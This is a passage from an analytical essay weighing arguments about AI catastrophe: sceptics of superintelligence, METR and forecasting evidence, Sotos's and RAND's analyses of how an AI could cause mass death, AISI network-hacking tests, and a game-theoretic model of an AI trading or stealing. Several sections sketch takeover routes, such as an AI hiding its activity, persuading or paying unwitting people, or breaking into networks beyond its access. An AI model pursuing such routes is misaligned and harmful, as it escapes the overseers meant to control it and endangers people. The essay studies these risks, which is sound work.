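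Similar complaints go back some years. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been working on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). PC Gamer reports that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, has also resigned. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that Anthropic was started by safety staff who had left OpenAI, so an earlier wave of departures added a competitor to the race.

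Resignations are weak evidence on their own, because contented employees seldom announce why they are staying. Hubinger's admission is stronger evidence, because he still works at the company and had reason to defend it. Some evidence also suggests that competition does not rule out every pause. Fortune reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training during investigations in the summer of 2026. But a short pause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up the lead.

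### Objections and replies

People who expect a sudden loss of control think this view gets the order of events wrong. A misaligned superintelligence that arrived in the next few years could take over long before any government stopped needing taxpayers. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent. Better courts and regulators also would not show engineers how to give a machine the right goals.

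Defenders of the single-process view can reply that a sudden takeover also begins with an institutional failure, because someone has to build the system before it has been made safe. That is often a fair description of a race between developers, but a careful developer with no rivals could still misjudge a very hard technical problem. If every such mistake counts as institutional failure, the view becomes true by definition and doesn't help identify what to fix.

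Sceptics about superintelligence object that the gradual story relies on much the same assumption as the sudden one, since Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI could match or outperform people in nearly all intellectual work. If Narayanan is right that people will keep the work that falls between tasks, employers and governments will still need them. Defenders of the gradual story can reply that it requires neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion, only systems good and cheap enough to replace most workers. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires even less. But the less work AI is assumed to take over, the weaker the conclusion, because a state that still needed half its workers would have to bargain with them.

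It would also be hard to tell from wages whether the process had begun. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A healthy job market is therefore only weak evidence against their view. They suggest other measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

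*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, that people would fight back. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group allow for feedback that makes the process worse but not for feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI.

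The government needed soldiers to defeat the Luddites. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make protest easier to predict and suppress. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička thinks resistance might start early, because people act on what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before anyone has built it.

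## Whether machines can exceed human intelligence, and how far they have

People may fight over powerful AI before it exists, but the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous assumes that somebody can build one. Newport doubts that anybody can. Other critics accept that machines will surpass people at many things, but deny that this will happen quickly or extend to everything. There is now a good deal of evidence, and the picture depends on whether machines are compared with a typical professional, the best expert or a group.

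### The argument in principle

Human brains are physical objects that already do everything an AGI would have to do, so some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent. It would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the best arrangement possible. It had to grow from cells and run on energy from food, and natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, regardless of their scientific ability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation.

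Machines escape some of the limits of human brains, since engineers can make them faster and larger, and can copy them. This doesn't prove that engineers will find a design for superintelligence, but anyone who calls it impossible has to name something about brains that no machine could match.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes close to denying that machines can exceed human intelligence in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. In theory any computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited time and memory, so Kelly thinks that human-like thought at a useful speed may need something like human tissue. He may be right about human-like thought, but he also points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and a machine could similarly surpass people without thinking as they do. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people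 are not already at the maximum. In 2017 the best evidence was that machines outperformed people at arithmetic and board games.

### Good's feedback argument

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would build an even better designer, and so on, so that machine intelligence would rise ever faster. This acceleration does not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before, as Benthall argued. The table shows how many times a system would double its own ability if the first doubling took a year and each later one took less time, the same time or more time than the one before.

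| Time each doubling takes | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent less than the last | 2 | 7 | No limit |
| The same as the last | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 25 percent more than the last | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, the doublings come so fast that in theory the system would complete infinitely many by the end of the fifth year. In practice it would run out of chips, electricity or some other resource. Ten doublings in ten years would make the system about a thousand times more capable, and five would make it 32 times more capable. After two years the rows differ by only one doubling, so it is hard to distinguish an explosion from a slowdown with a short run of measurements.

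The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to expect something like the last row. Good ideas become harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A system that improves in most respects may still be limited by the one that doesn't improve, and energy and money are limited too. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and weather forecasting. Thorstad adds that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

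This argument is against rapid, large gains in machine intelligence, and machines could still surpass people gradually. The chip example also supports the other side, because chips kept improving for decades as the industry put more researchers on the problem, even though each doubling got harder. A company that can run more copies of an AI researcher could add researchers much faster, so the outcome depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work.

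In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says he thinks it entirely feasible that AI systems will improve themselves, but he expects the process to level off. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. Kaplan is right that there must be a limit, but the browser became a hundred times faster without reaching its limit, and the limit for intelligence could be just as far above human intelligence.

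### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kaplan and Kelly both object to the idea of a single scale on which machines overtake people. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this objection most carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, one reasonable formula could rank a system above people while another ranked it below. They call AI "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects reliably under a huge range of conditions but still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle.

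Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a good argument against relying on any one test of intelligence. A high IQ score does not show that a system is generally intelligent, and a silly mistake does not show that it isn't, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people are stupid.

The measurement problem is a weaker argument against superintelligence. A system that did better than people at nearly every task, which is all Bostrom's definition requires, would score higher under any formula that didn't put most of the weight on the exceptions. One reader commented under Kaplan's essay that the measurement problem doesn't matter if the systems keep getting better at programming, mathematics and much else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not claim to have shown that such a system is impossible, but they think machines are much more likely to far exceed people in many areas and fall short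 in others.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the gaps will close. A company can pay to record people doing whatever AI does badly, then add the recordings to the next round of training. That should work better for preparing accounts than for skills that people cannot easily demonstrate. But at least one gap has narrowed without such recordings. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Google models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

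### Doubts about the method

Newport says that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough, and many researchers have agreed. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took this view, as did over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that one reason academics and companies disagree is that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is betting on them.

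Even if LeCun's claim is true, it may matter little, because companies no longer rely on scaling alone. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems and the training process rewards its successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newport also points out that systems that study proteins or drive cars have very little to do with language models. He means this as reassurance that AI can progress without the big laboratories, but it also means developers have more than one route to more capable AI.

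### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing a machine with an unaided person. Technology accounts for most of the difference between people today and their prehistoric ancestors, so they think an AI should be compared with a person, or preferably a team, who can use AI and other software. By that standard, every advance in AI also makes the people in the comparison more capable.

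That is true as long as the person contributes something. In chess, a grandmaster now adds little to a good program, so describing the pair as "a person with a tool" overstates the person's part. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think that few real-world tasks allow it to exceed human performance by so much.

None of these critics has shown that superintelligence is impossible. Newport and Kelly come closest, but they mostly argue that nobody knows that it is possible. LeCun doubts one method of building it. Thorstad and Kaplan doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machine intelligence will be broad enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will get far ahead of the people using them.

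### Against the best experts: mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams writes that the proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

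In September, OpenAI solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. One person working without sleep would need a century to put in as many hours, but an AI can be copied and the copies can work at the same time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

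In mathematics, AI has matched the best human experts. It has arguably surpassed them, since generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That answers Kelly's question about whether people are already at the maximum, at least for proofs. But proofs suit current training methods unusually well because a computer can check them.

### Long tasks

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the AI, and fits a curve to the AI's success rate as the tasks get longer. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for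 eight hours. Nor does it mean that AI could replace an employee for a day, because the tasks are self-contained and the people METR times are as new to them as a freelancer would be.

The best AI time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact rate depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

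Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80 percent success with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own work. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than inside Google. Some of that gap may come from real assignments that nobody could have completed, a criticism Naam acknowledges. But such assignments are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap, and METR says that AI does worse on messier tasks.

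METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

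That is a very fast rise for thirteen months, but it still means failing most of the jobs. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on work from its own office and got a similar impression, since none met the standard it expects of an employee. The same model can therefore help to prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove and still fall short as a junior colleague, roughly as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

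### Against a team of forecasters

One direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is their 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that closely matches this test, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

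The prediction has held so far, but narrowly. It would fail if the bots pulled clearly ahead, and the case for it would be much stronger if they stayed level for several years. Ten forecasters are also a small group compared with a ministry or a large company. Nobody has run a comparable contest against an organisation of that kind, so there is little direct evidence about whether AI can outdo one at its own work.

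### Research on AI itself

Good's feedback loop depends on whether AI can do AI research. The largest claimed effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that Salvaggio criticised. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and took no payment beyond free use of its models. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further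 acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose that extra computing power and better algorithms each supply half of normal progress. To double the total without adding computing power any faster, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which need computing power. If output is the square root of labour times computing power, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase, because the easy discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

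The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, by the same arithmetic it requires only about three times the labour.

Other companies report less. In *Research acceleration*, a pair of reports from autumn 2026, OpenAI measured its own use of agents. In September, it said it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities. In November, it estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training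 runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

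Epoch AI tested whether models could do research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently invented a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen this method to invent one that worked as well. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

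These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR measured how fast a company moves when people and AI work together, while Epoch measured what AI can discover alone. AI could greatly speed up coding and experiments while people still supplied the new ideas. But if people kept doing a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI got. An intelligence explosion would probably require AI to do that last tenth too, and according to Epoch's evidence, it could not do so in October 2026.

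### How past forecasts have done

People who expected slow progress have made some large mistakes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Unlikely events do sometimes happen, so a single surprise proves little, but specialists have also guessed low. METR's finding on Anthropic surprised some of its own staff, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

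People who expected fast progress have a better, though mixed, record of predicting AI capabilities. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. *AI 2027* at first overestimated the pace of progress. It projected that AI would score 85 percent on a standard test of software repair by the summer of 2025, when the best score was about 75, according to a commenter in tdo's thread. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Amodei once said that AGI could come as early as 2026, but in December of that year the best system on the Remote Labor Index was still failing most of its jobs.

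Even corrections to forecasts can be premature. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the best time horizon was 27 hours. METR had made its tasks harder in the meantime, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the original guess now looks quite good.

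### What a sceptic can still hold

Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, but thinks sceptics can no longer responsibly dismiss AI systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that the technique behind them is about to stop producing progress. In Williams's view, a responsible sceptic can still expect slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society than proponents predict.

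The evidence from paid work, METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's research test supports that position reasonably well. Williams also argues that, as a general rule, extraordinary things rarely happen. That rule deserves less weight than in 2022, because similar caution may well have led the superforecasters to estimate only 2.3 percent.

Williams adds that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that superintelligence might arrive soon, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

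## Whether greater intelligence would bring the power to cause mass death

A superintelligence could kill large numbers of people only by getting hold of something dangerous, such as weapons, laboratories, power grids or people willing to act for it. Arguments for danger are often vague about how it would do this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, reconstructs one that four speakers share: AI overtakes people, a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and people therefore cannot control AI. The middle step assumes that greater intelligence already includes the power to exploit others.

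### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the step from greater intelligence to greater power. A system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, depends on its tools, access and permission as well as its capability, meaning what it can do in a task. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI. They argue that once capability and power are separated, it no longer follows that a superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

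Suppose an AI system works out how to open a dam's gates at the worst possible moment. It can open them only if it can reach the controls and the dam's operators can't override it. Greater intelligence does not by itself give the system access to the controls.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring something about, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A machine with no body has little "power to" on its own, but it could have a great deal of power over people. The worst mass killings in history have mostly depended on some people's power over others.

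As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people owe most of their advantage over their prehistoric ancestors to technology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, partly agrees in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He attributes humanity's power to cognitive abilities combined with inherited culture and technology. But an AI would inherit the same books, software and factories, so humanity's slow rise is a poor guide to how long an AI would take to gain power.

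### How a system could get access

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 guide that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. This is partly a description of the present and partly a policy recommendation, which companies have commercial reasons to ignore. An assistant that can send an email and issue a refund is worth more than one that can only draft the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access its task requires, but bigger tasks require more access.

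*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that companies and governments are racing to build superhuman AI largely because they believe that "intelligence = power". Each hopes to hold that power without losing control of it. If they expected their systems to remain clever but powerless, they would have much less reason to race.

A system might also gain access that nobody meant to give it, by persuading people, paying them or hacking. Sam Altman, whose company sells AI, expects AI to become far more persuasive than any person long before it surpasses people in general intelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his post but gives no measurement to support the prediction. Still, fraudsters already get into bank accounts and offices using ordinary human persuasion. Keeping thousands of people working on something monstrous is much harder, because they talk to one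 another and some will report it.

With money, an AI could rely less on persuasion. An AI that can complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard could in principle earn money and hire people who don't know the purpose of their work. Banks are supposed to check who their customers are, but the AI could keep its money in a human accomplice's account.

A clever system without access can do little, but few companies want to sell a system like that.

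### An intelligence cut off from the world

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, takes the distinction further in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He separates a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts. Weapons and laboratories are peripheral systems, and so is speech, because words can start wars. An intelligence with no peripheral systems could not hurt anyone, however clever or malicious it was. It would resemble a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can barely move or communicate.

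The amount of harm depends heavily on the peripheral system. The smallpox virus has no intelligence, yet it devastated the Aztecs. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he had the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos observes that Stalin, with the same brain, could not have done this in Switzerland.

The example is less reassuring than Sotos intends. Stalin did need the Soviet state, but he used his intelligence to gain control of it. He became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922, a largely administrative post, and used its control over appointments to promote allies and outmanoeuvre better-known rivals. A superintelligence that began with only the ability to talk might gain power in a similar way, and speech is the one peripheral system that nearly every useful AI has.

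Sotos's point about time is stronger. A machine could become superintelligent in minutes and immediately devise a perfect plan, but if the plan needed billions of doses of something, or equipment installed all over the world, making and moving these things would still take time. People could use that time to stop the plan. But if the machine hid what it was doing, they might not know they had to, so it would be safer to secure the dangerous equipment beforehand.

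Sotos mainly advises governments to assume the worst about whoever or whatever might be in control, and to limit what they could do with the means available. His model is the American effort to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches, which he calls flawed but so far successful. He contrasts this with the systems that supply food, water, energy and information, many of which people have connected to the internet without similar protection. He doubts that it would take a superintelligence to bring down a country that cannot block 48 billion automated nuisance calls a year.

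Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might foresee and evade every human defence, which would seem to make work on defences pointless. Sotos replies that superintelligence may never appear, whereas dangerous people with specialised software already exist. Better-guarded laboratories would protect against those people even if useless against a superintelligence.

He then argues that superintelligence would add little risk, because people with specialised software would pose nearly every threat first. He supports this with a formula in which the machine is one more party able to end civilisation. But his chart of threats includes "new inventions", which appear only with a superintelligence. Securing existing laboratories and weapons would not necessarily protect against a weapon nobody had thought of.

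### RAND's study of extinction

In a 2025 study, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. Vermeer described the results in Scientific American.

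| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most likely not, even if AI launched every warhead | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Climate change from much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | An AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale without inspectors stopping it |

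The team's hypothesis did not fully hold, since pathogens and the stronger gases both remained possible. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard for AI to wipe out humanity, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome any human response.

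Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to finish the job after society had begun to collapse.

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. The team thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

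Causing mass death requires much less than causing human extinction. An AI could help start a nuclear war without aiming for extinction or surviving the war itself. A human user could intend the harm, or it could happen by mistake. But the AI, or the people it was helping or deceiving, would still need to control something dangerous, so this condition matters most for preventing deaths in the millions.

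The study is a weaker test of what MIRI fears. A superintelligence that took over land and energy, for instance, could kill people as a side effect. Such deaths would not require the first condition, and they aren't among the routes in the table. The team also studied dangers that people already understand, and three specialists cannot list what something far cleverer than they are would invent. But this objection is hard to answer by any method, because nobody can rule out a technology without knowing what it is. The study shows that the known routes are difficult, and those who think an unknown route would be easy have so far offered little evidence.

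Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Sotos gives much the same advice. Vermeer also supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the risk is highly uncertain.

### What the network tests show

The clearest evidence that AI can gain access for itself comes from hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version was the first to get through a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

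AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers gave it stronger defences and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never took control.

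The researchers gave the models only an objective. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI acknowledged several limits of the test. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also turned off one standard defence because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking through the outer machines.

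The setup error and the missing defenders matter most, because the models skipped a stage that a real attacker would have to complete and could take 15 hours or more without anyone trying to remove them. But AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39 percent of challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". So the rapid improvement does not seem to be peculiar to AISI's simulation, and these models still can't break into some systems.

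Outside the laboratory, most break-ins have been less sophisticated. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported this in September, and there had been no comparable rise in attacks by then. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

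In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". AI makes it possible to find and exploit these weaknesses on a much larger scale. This supports Sotos's emphasis on securing networks and means that an AI's power depends partly on how careless people have been. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure will reach Britain within two years.

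These findings are strong evidence against the idea that an AI confined to a computer can reach only what its owners connect to it, but much weaker evidence about whether it could kill on a large scale. Zero Energy ended when a model obtained an administrator's credentials. To cause mass death through a power grid, an attacker would have to get from office computers to the equipment and do lasting damage in many places faster than engineers could repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others. AISI tested an early step, which a faulty router made somewhat easier.

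It is also unclear how many people would die if internet-connected systems failed together. Sotos includes such a failure among his threats but calls it debatable, because civilisation managed well enough in 1995 without depending on the internet. But in 1995 shops and hospitals had paper records and staff trained to work without the internet, and many no longer do.

### Would a superintelligence have reason to cooperate?

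Having the power to kill people does not give a system a reason to do it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson assumes that a superintelligence wants resources, is stronger than people and cares nothing for their welfare, and asks when it would still trade with them. He starts with a machine that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or punish it, for example by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

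Suppose the machine gains 6 by trading and 10 by stealing without punishment, but loses 5 if it steals and people punish it. If people lose 8 by accepting the theft but only 3 by taking the zinc back and punishing the machine, they would punish it. The machine can predict this, so it trades. If people would instead lose 12 by punishing it, they would do better to accept the theft, and the machine would steal. With these invented numbers, a machine unsure how people would respond should trade if it estimates the chance of punishment at more than about 27 percent.

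Thompson then removes the possibility of punishment and considers three harder cases.

1. Several superintelligences compete for what people produce, and people can move from one to another. A machine that takes too much drives them away and loses future income.
2. One superintelligence rules everyone, and people can't leave. If it is patient, it takes only part of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat would, because ruined people produce less.
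3. The superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so the machine has to pay in advance for anything extra.

People become worse off from one case to the next, but Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the machine nor escape it, and that the machine cares only about the short term.

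The argument usefully corrects the assumption that a stronger party always destroys a weaker one, but it rules out fewer dangers than it appears to. In the second case, humanity survives under a ruler it cannot remove, which is an existential catastrophe if the arrangement is permanent. A system that expects to become too strong to punish also has a reason to trade now and steal later.

More importantly, all three of the harder cases depend on people making something the machine wants. Farmers keep cattle alive for their milk and meat, but have no such reason to keep the wild animals that lived on the land before. If robots could mine zinc more cheaply than people, and people were using land or electricity that the machine wanted, people could not threaten it by refusing to work.

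The fourth condition in RAND's study is that the AI could keep operating without people. Until machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working. Automating those industries would remove an obstacle to extinction and one of the AI's reasons to avoid causing it.

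## Whether such systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend

Thompson simply assumes that the hypothetical machine does not care about people. A real system would get its aims from its builders, who presumably don't want to die. In autumn 2026, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about whether a system could end up with aims its builders did not intend.

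### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, but he stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". Alexander (2026) answered his arguments on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker published a much longer essay on the subject on 23 November.

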